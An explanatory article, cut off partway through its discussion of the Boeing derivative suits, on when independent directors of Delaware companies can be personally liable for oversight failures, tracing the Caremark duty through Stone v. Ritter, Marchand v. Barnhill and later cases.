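# Personal liability of independent directors for failures of oversight

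## How an oversight failure could cost an independent director money

Independent directors are members of a company's board who do not work for the company and have no material tie to it apart from the board seat. Their main job is to oversee the people who run it. If they fail badly and the company or its investors lose money, American courts can hold them personally liable for the loss. Very few ever pay anything, because a demanding legal standard and several procedural hurdles protect them. If a claim gets past those, the company or its insurer normally pays in the director's place. This matters to anyone who hopes that liability will make directors more careful, including people designing a board committee to oversee the safety of an AI developer's models.

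### Boards, independent directors and committees

Most large American public companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law usually governs the duties their directors owe them. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In a large company, the board nearly always directs others. It appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and meets a few times a year to review the rest.

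The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE (2026), requires most companies it lists to have a majority of independent directors. A director counts as independent only if the board determines that the director has no material relationship with the company. Some ties automatically disqualify a person, such as having worked for the company in the past three years, or having received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding board fees and pensions. Owning even a large number of shares does not by itself disqualify anyone, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

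Legal scholars often use the older term "outside director", and some use it more loosely than "independent director". Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, apply it to any director of a public company who does not serve in management. This includes some people who would fail the exchange's independence test, such as a partner in a firm that earns large fees from the company.

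A board can hand part of its work to a committee of one or more directors. In Delaware, the committee can then make binding decisions using any powers the board has given it, apart from a few the board can't delegate, such as changing the bylaws.

The audit committee is the best-developed example. At the NYSE it has at least three members, all independent and all able to read financial statements or willing to learn soon. It helps the board oversee the company's accounts, its legal and regulatory compliance, its outside auditor and its internal audit staff. The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a federal rule that grew out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires the committee to appoint, pay and supervise the outside auditor and to set up a channel for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously. It also lets the committee hire its own lawyers and advisers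 at the company's expense.

Those powers matter because independent directors work part-time. Many have a full-time job elsewhere or sit on several boards. Most of what they know about the company comes from the officers they supervise, who also prepare the board papers. Under Delaware law, a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts is "fully protected" in doing so.

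For example, federal investigators suspected Caremark International, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, of paying doctors to refer patients. According to the Delaware judgment, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the directors had asked questions and received reassuring answers. Lawyers had advised them that the company's contracts with doctors were lawful. In February 1993 the outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported to the board's ethics committee that it had found no material weakness in Caremark's controls. Eighteen months later a grand jury indicted the company, alleging among other things that one Minneapolis doctor had received over $1.1 million, starting in 1986, to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark marketed.

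### Bad decisions, carelessness and bad faith

Suppose a company makes brake parts and a faulty batch injures people. In one version, the directors had studied a cheaper alloy, questioned the engineers and approved it, and the alloy failed. In a second, they never thought to ask for the test results. In a third, they knew that nobody was sending them test results and that it was their job to get them, but they did nothing. A Delaware court would treat the three boards very differently, even though the injuries are the same.

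The directors who chose the wrong alloy made a bad decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not hold directors liable for a decision that turns out badly if they made it in good faith and on reasonable information.

The directors who never thought to ask were careless, and carelessness can breach the duty of care if it amounts to gross negligence. Directors who committed such a breach once faced a real risk of having to pay damages. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had sold their company, Trans Union, without adequately informing themselves. Many Delaware companies have since adopted a charter provision that, as the law firm Akin Gump describes it, frees directors from paying damages for breaches of care if they acted in good faith.

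Directors who knew and did nothing acted in bad faith, so the charter provision does not cover their conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court explained the term in a case about the Walt Disney Company's hiring and dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz. The court rejected the shareholders' argument that deciding without enough information or deliberation was itself bad faith. According to The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails* (2006), a law-firm memo on the ruling, bad faith requires either an intent to do harm or "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", and gross negligence is not enough.

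The claimant has to persuade a court that the directors knew they were neglecting their oversight duties. This is difficult because careless and deliberate neglect can leave the same record, with no agenda item, no report and nothing in the minutes. Delaware judges set a high bar. In the Caremark line of cases, they look for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, a phrase the Delaware Supreme Court quoted from the original judgment.

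### Who can act against a director

A shareholder can sue the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Any recovery goes to the company, not the shareholder. In the Caremark litigation, shareholders sued to make the directors repay the company for about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Their first complaint was dated August 5, 1994, one day after the indictment in Minnesota.

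The claim in a derivative suit belongs to the company, and the board normally decides what to do with it. So a shareholder must first give the board a chance to deal with the matter or else, as Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* sets out, explain in detail why the board is incapable of doing so. The Caremark defendants argued that the complaints failed this test, but the parties settled before the court decided the point. Allen lists seven terms of the proposed settlement, none of which required a director to pay anything. Most concern payments to doctors and the supervision of contracts, and one created a four-member compliance committee that would meet at least four times a year.

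Investors can also sue for their own losses and keep what they win. They usually do this through a securities class action, in which people who bought the company's shares claim that it misled them. An oversight failure can lead to such a claim indirectly if, for example, directors fail to notice that managers have falsified the accounts and then sign a document containing the false figures. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers misstatements in the documents a company files to register securities for sale, while section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers fraud more broadly. These suits are common. Black and colleagues cite a count of 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004, of which 1,754 had settled by the end of that period.

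If the company goes bankrupt, a trustee can take over its legal claims, including those against its own directors, and pursue them for the creditors' benefit. The directors then no longer control whether the company sues, and the company may no longer have the money to cover their costs. Insolvency also matters in investors' suits. Unless the company is insolvent, Black and colleagues see no significant risk that an outside director who was not dishonest will pay personally.

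Finally, regulators can act without a shareholder's complaint or the board's consent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek a money penalty from a director, or an order barring the director from serving at any public company. The Department of Labor can sue directors who had authority over an employee retirement plan that held the company's shares. But the company is often easier to pursue. At Caremark, the government obtained a guilty plea and large payments from the company but charged no senior officer or director.

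### Liability on paper and money out of pocket

Black and colleagues use the term "nominal liability" for cases in which a court holds an outside director liable, or the director agrees to a settlement, but someone else pays, such as the company, its insurer or a major shareholder. An out-of-pocket payment is one the director makes from personal assets, without reimbursement, for damages, a settlement or legal fees.

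The collapse of MiniScribe, a disk drive maker, led to an extreme case of nominal liability. The founder of an investment bank that had put money into the company was an outside director and served on its audit committee. After an accounting fraud, a Texas jury awarded the plaintiffs $20 million in actual damages and $530 million in punitive damages, including a large award against this director. The case then settled, and the bank paid on his behalf.

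The directors in *Van Gorkom* paid a small amount themselves. The case settled for $23.5 million, of which Trans Union's insurance covered $10 million. By the public account, the family that controlled Trans Union's acquirer paid the rest and asked only that each director give $135,000 to charity. The outside directors' contributions came to $1.35 million, equal to about 6 percent of the settlement, and Trans Union's chief executive made the contributions for several directors who could not easily afford them. Such payments are rare. Black and colleagues found only thirteen cases of any kind between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors had paid out of pocket, and Cheffins, Black and Klausner (2004), in *Outside Directors and Lawsuits*, judged the risk "tiny" in all seven countries they examined.

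### The expected cost

A simple product shows why the risk can be so small even though lawsuits are common. For a director whose board has failed in its oversight:

expected cost = chance of discovery × chance of a claim × chance that the claim succeeds or settles × share that nobody reimburses × amount

Each chance assumes the step before it has happened. The amount is what the director would owe if nobody else paid. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

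| | No protection | Others pay 99 percent | Courts dismiss nearly every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a claim | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that it succeeds or settles | 40% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Share that nobody reimburses | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Amount | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost | $600,000 | $6,000 | $7,500 |

With no protection, the director faces an expected cost of $600,000, which is enough to motivate most people to read their board papers. If the company and its insurer pay 99 percent, the director's expected cost falls to $6,000, even though discovery, lawsuits and settlements are as likely as before. A court system that dismisses nearly every claim has about the same effect, even if nobody reimburses the director, because the expected cost is a product of several factors and is small when any one of them is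 close to zero.

Raising the other factors therefore adds little to the expected cost. In the middle column, doubling the damages to $10 million raises the expected cost from $6,000 to $12,000. Raising the unreimbursed share from 1 percent to 20 percent instead would raise it to $120,000.

The product is a simplification and could mislead. The factors are not independent, because a failure big enough to bankrupt the company tends to produce the largest claims and also removes the company as a source of reimbursement. The 1 percent in the middle column might therefore mean that, of every hundred directors who settle, one pays all $5 million and the others pay nothing, rather than that each pays 1 percent of the bill. The average is the same, but a cautious person may well worry more about being the one who pays than an expected cost of $6,000 would suggest.

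The formula also leaves out the cost of a successful defence, because it counts only claims that succeed or settle. This omission makes little difference at a solvent company with ordinary insurance. But Black and colleagues describe a "can't afford to win" situation, in which the company is insolvent, the insurance is missing or too small, and the director must either pay lawyers to fight a weak claim or pay the claimant to settle.

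The formula also leaves out harms other than financial loss. A lawsuit can take up years of a director's time and damage the director's reputation, even if someone else pays the lawyers. Black and colleagues regard these burdens, rather than direct financial loss, as the main threat to an outside director who performs poorly.

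## The Delaware duty of oversight, from Caremark to Marchand

Before 1996, directors of Delaware companies had little reason to think they needed a system for detecting wrongdoing. The leading case was *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), in which employees had broken the antitrust laws and shareholders argued that the directors ought to have known. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion.

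William Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, had a chance to revisit that rule when he reviewed the Caremark settlement. To decide whether the settlement was fair to Caremark's shareholders, he had to estimate how strong their claims were, which meant working out what duty the directors had owed.

### A duty to have an information system

Allen read *Graham* narrowly. Directors may assume that employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect otherwise, but they can't go without information, because a board needs timely information to supervise a company. He noted that federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 had sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime and given companies strong reasons to have compliance programmes. A rational director acting in good faith, he reasoned, would take that into account.

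Allen concluded that a director must "attempt in good faith to assure that a corporate information and reporting system" exists, one "which the board concludes is adequate". This gives directors a lot of room, because an honest attempt that fails is not a breach, and the board, not a judge, decides how detailed the reports should be. Allen also accepted that no sensible system would catch every violation.

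The test for liability is even more forgiving. Allen required a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight to show a lack of good faith, and his example was an "utter failure to attempt" to set up a reasonable reporting system. He thought this high bar was good for shareholders because it would make qualified people more willing to serve on boards while still giving them a reason to do the job properly. He described this kind of claim, now called a Caremark claim, as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

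Allen found essentially no evidence of a sustained failure of oversight by Caremark's own directors. The company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual, a confidential hotline and a rule that regional officers must approve each contract with a doctor.

Chancellor Allen's opinion in Caremark left two things unsettled. Because the opinion approved a settlement, his account of the duty was one trial judge's prediction of what the Delaware Supreme Court would say. He also treated oversight as part of the duty of care, and wrote that one thing plaintiffs could prove was that the directors "should have known" about the violations. That phrase sounds like carelessness, which is hard to square with a test based on good faith.

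### Two routes to liability

The Delaware Supreme Court took up both points ten years later in a case about AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches in six states and more than 11,600 employees. According to Casebriefsco's *Stone v. Ritter*, a summary of the case, two men had run a Ponzi scheme. Federal law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and AmSouth's employees had failed to do so. The bank paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit against fifteen current and former directors, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020) recounts.

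The shareholders lost. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, affirmed the dismissal and adopted Allen's standard. He also restated it as two separate routes to liability, in a passage that Compliance Week reproduces:

- The directors utterly failed to set up any reporting or information system or controls.
- The directors set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

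On either route, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. That disposed of "should have known".

The second route usually involves red flags, which are warnings to the directors of a violation or danger that requires action. If there are none, the court looks at what the directors did to make sure a reasonable reporting system existed. As Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) explains, the court does not second-guess directors just because things turned out badly. AmSouth's directors had such a system and employees broke the rules in spite of it, so the size of the penalties made no difference to the directors' liability.

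### Why the duty belongs under loyalty

Holland also moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. Lawyers mostly associate loyalty with conflicts of interest, such as a director selling land to the company at an inflated price, and the AmSouth directors had done nothing like that. But Holland reasoned that directors who act in bad faith, in the sense of the Disney ruling, are disloyal too. Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets the Duty to Act in Good Faith* points out that they need not have gained anything by it. Gibson Dunn (2006) describes bad faith as one way of breaching loyalty. Good faith is not a third duty alongside care and loyalty.

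Whether a failure of oversight breaches the duty of loyalty or the duty of care determines whether directors can be liable for damages, because the charter provisions that spread after *Van Gorkom* do not protect them against claims for breach of loyalty. Caremark had such a provision, and its directors had cited it in seeking to dismiss the suit. If oversight had remained a matter of care, the same argument would have defeated almost any oversight claim for damages against directors whose company had the provision.

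Treating oversight as part of the duty of loyalty stops directors from relying on a charter provision that protects them from damages, but the shareholder now has to prove what the directors knew. The change helped shareholders who could prove deliberate neglect, but not those who could prove only carelessness, because most charters already barred damages for it.

### The listeria outbreak at Blue Bell

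For years after *Stone*, the first route to liability looked almost theoretical, because nearly every company has some kind of reporting system. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who sits on the board of Blue Bell Creameries, told Bloomberg Government (*Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, 2026) that nobody had expected a board to be caught under such a high standard for liability. Then a case about Blue Bell reached the Delaware Supreme Court.

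Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had three production facilities at the start of 2015 and sold through grocery stores in 23 states, according to National Geographic's *Without Blue Bell, It's a Summer Without Ice Cream for Texans*. Listeria, a bacterium that lives in soil and water, is a constant danger in this business. Pasteurisation kills it, but any that gets into the product afterwards can multiply even in a refrigerator.

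According to the allegations summarized in StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a student case brief, inspectors raised concerns about Blue Bell's facilities between 2009 and 2013. Five tests came back positive for listeria in 2013. An outside laboratory reported another positive in January 2014, and there were ten positive tests over that year. Management received the reports, but the complaint alleged that the board did not. VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, another case brief, notes the shareholder's claim that the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings never mentioned the reports.

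On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell executives learned that listeria had turned up in the company's products in South Carolina. Three days later, Fortune (2015) reported, the company began retrieving ten products made on the same factory line, without telling the public why. Regulators did not insist on an announcement. The board met two days after the limited recall began and, according to StudyBuddy Pro, discussed listeria for the first time.

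The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention matched the bacterium to an unsolved 2014 outbreak at a hospital in Wichita, Kansas. Five patients who were already seriously ill had caught listeria, and three had died. Investigators confirmed that four of the five had drunk milkshakes made with Blue Bell ice cream. They eventually linked the company to ten cases going back to 2010.

Blue Bell announced a public recall in March. In April it extended the recall to all its products and shut down production. In May it laid off about 1,450 employees and furloughed 1,400 more. The company ran short of cash and accepted a private equity investment that diluted its existing shareholders. Its former chief executive, Paul Kruse, later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine.

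### The dismissal in Chancery

Jack Marchand, a shareholder whose stake had been diluted, demanded the company's records and then brought a derivative suit. He claimed that Kruse and a vice president, Greg Bridges, had disregarded the risk of contamination. He also brought a Caremark claim against the directors, alleging that they had no system to oversee food safety.

The Court of Chancery dismissed both claims, for reasons described by Mundiya, Eaton and colleagues (2019) in *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard*. The claim against the managers failed because Marchand was one director short of showing that most of the board could not fairly decide whether to sue them. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed that dismissal because it doubted the independence of W. J. Rankin, a retired executive who owed much of his long career at Blue Bell to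 the Kruse family.

Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights rejected the Caremark claim because Blue Bell did have monitoring, a reason that seems sensible on its face. The company had sanitation manuals, it paid outsiders to test and audit its plants, and its managers reported to the board on operations. Slights concluded that Marchand was really complaining about how well the monitoring had worked. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) describes this as a distinction between the existence of controls and their effectiveness. If *Stone* requires a complete failure to set up any system, a system that performs badly is enough to protect the directors.

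### What the Supreme Court found missing

In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Slights had counted monitoring anywhere in the company. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), looked for monitoring by the board. Marchand's allegations, which JD Supra lists, suggested that there was none:

- No board committee dealt with food safety.
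- No regular process or protocol required management to tell the board about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule for considering food-safety risks at regular intervals, such as every quarter.
- None of the minutes that Marchand cited suggested that the board had ever discussed food safety, as Hunton's *Board Oversight* notes.

Strine held that a court could reasonably infer from this that the directors had made no good-faith effort to learn about the risk the company depended on managing. Such a lack of effort is the "utter failure" in Allen's test and, under *Stone*, a breach of the duty of loyalty.

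The directors' lawyers answered that Blue Bell had complied with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the states. Strine accepted that the company had "nominally complied with FDA regulations", as quoted by JD Supra, but found this irrelevant. The rules governed what employees did in the plants, and employees could follow all of them without any test results reaching the directors.

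Plant-level testing found listeria repeatedly, but the results went no higher than management. Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors' Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks* concludes that management's compliance programmes are not enough by themselves to protect the board of a company with one line of business. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) likewise interprets the ruling to mean that a board that leaves compliance entirely to management may have failed in its duty.

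Strine was ruling on a complaint and had heard no evidence. At that stage a court takes the specific facts alleged in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. Marchand won the right to continue his case, which did not go to trial until February 2026.

### What "mission critical" adds

Strine called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell. The phrase now appears in almost every discussion of director oversight, and readers can easily read too much into it.

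*Marchand* solves a problem with the first route to liability, which requires that a board "utterly" fail to set up a reporting system. Any large company has some reporting system, if only for its accounts, so if any system were enough, no large company's board could be liable by this route. After *Marchand*, a court looks for a board-level system covering the company's central compliance risks. A board that studies the sales figures every month but never hears about contamination can fail the test.

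Courts have not said precisely which risks count, and the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* finds no clear test in the cases. The clearest examples come from companies with a single business that could not keep operating if they broke the rules governing it. But courts have also applied the idea to one important operation within a larger company. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer writing in 2026, gives the example of a bank's anti-money-laundering controls.

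Money-laundering controls, his example, were what failed at AmSouth, but its directors would probably still win today because they had a reporting system and had not knowingly ignored its reports. Even when a risk is mission-critical, carelessness is not bad faith, and directors do not have to guarantee that the system works. In a 2019 case about the drug developer Clovis Oncology, however, the Court of Chancery said that boards must exercise oversight "more rigorously" when a risk is mission-critical. This probably means that judges will expect to see more effort before they believe it was made in good faith.

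### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

In Delaware, Caremark claims mostly concern positive law, meaning the statutes and regulations that bind the company. They seldom succeed against directors who let the company take too much business risk, even though a bad business decision can lose it as much money as a crime.

The distinction goes back to Allen's opinion. The information system he described should inform the board about both the company's legal compliance and its business performance, but he mentioned liability only for losses caused by "non-compliance with applicable legal standards".

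Shareholders invest in a company so that it will take risks, and some of those risks will end in large losses. If shareholders could bring a Caremark claim over any loss by arguing that the directors should have monitored the risk better, the business judgment rule would no longer protect directors. Directors are not, however, free to break the law because it is profitable.

Hackers used SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' networks, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for a company that provides online services. But it dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break any positive law or otherwise acted in bad faith.

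The judge did not rule out liability for a business risk, but suggested it would take an "extreme hypothetical". The Safra Center infers from the decision that a claim might succeed if the company relied on something to an extraordinary degree, the danger was widespread, and industry rules or other non-binding standards called for directors to act on it. At Blue Bell, legal risk was easy to tell from business risk because detailed regulations cover the making of ice cream. Directors who neglect a product's danger are much safer from a Caremark claim if no statute yet addresses that danger, however many people it could hurt.

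### Officers owe the duty too

Blue Bell's directors could say that nobody had told them about the tests, but its managers had received the results. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight.

An officer's duty covers the officer's own area. A head of human resources, for example, is not responsible for monitoring the accounts. Within the officer's area, as Meson explains, both routes in *Stone* apply. The officer must have adequate ways of finding out what is going wrong, and must not consciously ignore red flags. A chief compliance officer who certifies that a monitoring programme exists, without checking that it works, has not done enough. The board's oversight does not relieve officers of these duties.

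The ruling mostly helps independent directors. They rely on what officers tell them, and an officer who fails to report ten positive listeria tests now risks a Caremark claim himself. The directors still need their own system for getting such results.

### Two brake makers

The doctrine is easier to judge when applied to two boards that differ in one respect. Two hypothetical companies make only brake parts, which must meet a federal safety standard. At each company, one production line starts making parts that fail the standard. Engineers test the parts and record the failures, but the company ships them anyway, and people die.

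The first company's board has no safety committee and never puts safety on its agenda. Nobody expects managers to send it test results. At the second company, the audit committee gets a two-page safety summary every six months from the head of production, who averages the results from all the lines. The bad line fails 12 percent of its tests but makes only 5 percent of the parts. If the other lines fail 0.2 percent of theirs, the committee reads that the failure rate is about 0.8 percent and moves on to the next item.

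The first board is in the same position as Blue Bell's. A shareholder who could show these facts from the company's records should get past a motion to dismiss, but would still have to prove at trial that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

The second board would probably win because it has a reporting system for its central risk. The system is poor, and a careful director would have asked for the figures line by line, but failing to ask is only carelessness. The question in *Marchand* was which of these two companies Blue Bell resembled. Slights saw a company whose monitoring had worked badly, while Strine saw a board that had no monitoring.

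The second board could face liability if the facts were slightly different. If an engineer had attached a note to the summary giving the 12 percent figure, and the directors had read it and done nothing, the note would be a red flag and a plaintiff could use the second route. If the directors had known that the head of production used averages to hide bad results, and had kept relying on his summary because it was convenient, they could no longer claim to believe their system was adequate.

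Without such facts, the law treats the two boards very differently, although their companies' brakes are equally dangerous. The second company's customers might even be worse off, since a reassuring summary can stop directors from asking questions.

### Does *Marchand* reward paperwork?

After the ruling, law firms quickly advised clients to document board oversight. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) advised boards to keep records showing that they gave mission-critical subjects priority. Sullivan & Cromwell noted in a memo, which the food-safety blog barfblog reposted in *Faith-based food safety sucks*, that the decision relied heavily on missing procedures and minutes, and also recommended good records.

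If that is the lesson, a board can easily protect itself. It can form a committee, put safety on the agenda every quarter, have someone present a few slides and record in the minutes that a discussion took place. The second brake maker had done most of this. But a board whose members regularly visited the plants and argued with the engineers, but never wrote this down, might look in a lawsuit as if it had done nothing.

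Records matter so much partly because the court reads them early in the case. A shareholder who has not yet filed suit can't question the directors under oath, so the company's documents are usually the best evidence available. If the case continues, directors who did visit the plants can testify about it, but they will already have lost the early dismissal that a board with better records would have won.

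A better reply is that paperwork changes what directors know. If safety is on the agenda every quarter, someone has to prepare a report and decide whether to leave out ten positive tests. If the report includes them, the directors can no longer say they were unaware, and doing nothing exposes them to liability on the second route. Minutes that show the board had a reporting system may also be the best evidence that it ignored a warning.

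Judges could go further and ask whether the reports were any good, but they have been reluctant to, and Allen's opinion explains why. Someone judging a board after a disaster knows which figure mattered, while the directors had to pick it out beforehand from everything else they were reading. He thought that such second-guessing by "ill-equipped judges or juries" would harm investors in the end. The worry is reasonable, but the judges' reluctance leaves a large gap. The law can reach a board that had a warning in its paperwork, but not one whose reports are so bland that no warning ever appears in them, unless a shareholder can show that the directors wanted them that way.

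## How oversight suits are filtered and how they have ended since 2019

A shareholder who suspects that directors knowingly neglected their duty starts with very little evidence, because the minutes, board papers and emails belong to the company. The shareholder must get some of these records and use them to persuade a judge that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Many oversight suits end at this stage. Those that get further usually settle, and only one has gone through a full trial.

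### Getting the company's records

Section 220 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a shareholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder must show a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. *Delaware Court of Chancery and Delaware Supreme Court Top 10 Cases* (Manwaring, Carroll and Lagoumis, 2026) describes how the Delaware Supreme Court applied this standard in 2025 to a shareholder who wanted to know whether Amazon had broken competition law. The trial court had refused the request as too broad. The Supreme Court reversed because the shareholder needed only enough evidence to infer possible mismanagement. Government action can supply that evidence once it has moved beyond untested allegations, and the Federal Trade Commission's suit against Amazon had already survived a motion to dismiss.

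The standard is low, but it mostly helps shareholders whose company is already in trouble. A shareholder will struggle to find a credible basis for investigating a danger that has not yet hurt anyone or attracted a regulator's attention.

Shareholders also have to make their case for demand futility from these records. In 2025 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn halted discovery in a suit against Boeing's directors. She ruled that the shareholders had to rely on what they had obtained under Section 220, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

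In March 2025 Delaware narrowed what a shareholder can obtain. Bloomberg Government describes the change as a direct response to the growing number of oversight suits, and to some prominent companies' decisions to leave the state. The new law, Senate Bill 21, restricts "books and records" to a list of mostly formal documents, including:

- the charter, the bylaws and recent financial statements
- minutes of board and committee meetings
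- the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions
- directors' and officers' answers to questionnaires about their independence.

Emails and text messages are not on the list. If the company never kept minutes, a judge can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary.

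A company that keeps proper minutes can now usually withhold its emails from shareholders. This probably hurts red-flag claims more than claims that the board had no reporting system, because a warning may have reached a director by email or phone. A shareholder who claims there was no reporting system can use minutes that never mention safety, as Jack Marchand did at Blue Bell, and minutes are still available.

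The Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on whether these limits are constitutional, though it upheld other parts of the same law on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Validity of DGCL Amendments*, the shareholder was challenging Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* lists the two questions before the court: whether the law's safe harbours for deals with conflicted insiders took away too much of the Court of Chancery's power, and whether the law could eliminate claims that had already arisen.

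The court upheld the law on both points. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) notes that the decision covers sections 1 and 3 of the bill. The limits on records are in section 2, which the court did not rule on and which remains in force.

### Showing that the board could not decide

Directors usually answer an oversight suit with a motion to dismiss. They argue that the shareholder should have let the board decide whether to sue, and also that the complaint describes no breach of duty. In oversight cases, the test for demand futility largely merges the two arguments.

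Delaware has used its present test since a 2021 case about Facebook. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, sets it out. The court goes through the board one director at a time and asks whether that person:

- gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability
- lacks independence from someone who did gain or does face liability.

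Any one of these disqualifies a director. If at least half the board is disqualified, the shareholder can sue without asking the board first.

Independent directors seldom profit from an oversight failure, so the shareholder usually has to show that they are likely to be liable for it. Carelessness is rarely enough, because company charters usually protect directors from liability for it. The shareholder must therefore use specific facts to make a convincing case of bad faith before questioning any witnesses. The case must also cover enough of the board, so even overwhelming evidence against five of twelve directors is insufficient.

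For example, a shareholder sued the directors of B. Riley Financial, claiming they had ignored warnings about the head of a large franchise business that the investment bank had helped take private. He was a friend of B. Riley's founder. Months after the deal closed, he was caught up in allegations of securities fraud at a separate asset management firm, and B. Riley wrote off much of its investment in the franchise business.

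Three directors had clear conflicts, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in April 2026 because most of the board did not. The court held that ordinary board fees, social media connections and past service together on another board do not make a director biased. The majority also did not face a substantial likelihood of liability for poor oversight. The board had an active audit committee, which hired several outside firms to investigate when concerns arose. The supposed red flags, such as falling projections and debt downgrades, were signs of a bad investment rather than a crime. The alleged fraud had also happened at another company, and the court declined to make directors responsible for detecting crimes by outsiders.

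Even defying a regulator's order may not be enough to show bad faith. The gene-sequencing company Illumina bought a cancer-detection business despite a European Commission order not to close the deal. Shareholders sued the directors, blaming them for a fine of about €432 million, a forced sale of the business and $3.09 billion in costs. Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti dismissed the suit in October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026).

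The European Court of Justice had by then decided that the Commission lacked jurisdiction, so the directors had broken no valid European law. They had also taken extensive legal advice and believed that the order did not bind the company. The second reason is more useful to other boards because few regulators' orders turn out to be void. A director who follows a lawyer's advice is hard to portray as knowingly breaking the law, even if the advice later proves wrong.

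### Boeing's two lawsuits

Boeing's directors have faced two oversight suits, both before Zurn. She let the first go ahead and dismissed the second.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and that no rule required management to report to the board on safety. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a problem for the company's image rather than a warning about the plane.

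The parties settled later that year. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to overhaul its board. It set up an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and a new internal safety organization that reported to the committee. Boeing also promised to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put them back. They did not record the removal or carry out a quality inspection afterwards. A special audit by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then identified 97 alleged breaches of FAA rules at Boeing and its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued.

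Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on August 13, 2026. She had joined the Delaware Supreme Court by then but returned to the Court of Chancery to decide the case. The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting in the period at issue, and the Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received regular reports on known risks, recent incidents and employees' safety concerns. It met within a day of the blowout, and some members visited the factory less than two weeks later.

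The pension funds tried to use this reporting against the directors. Their complaint included 95 pages of extracts from board and committee reports, and they argued that nearly every update on manufacturing problems was a red flag. Zurn objected that this would turn good reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She also rejected the warnings for more specific reasons.

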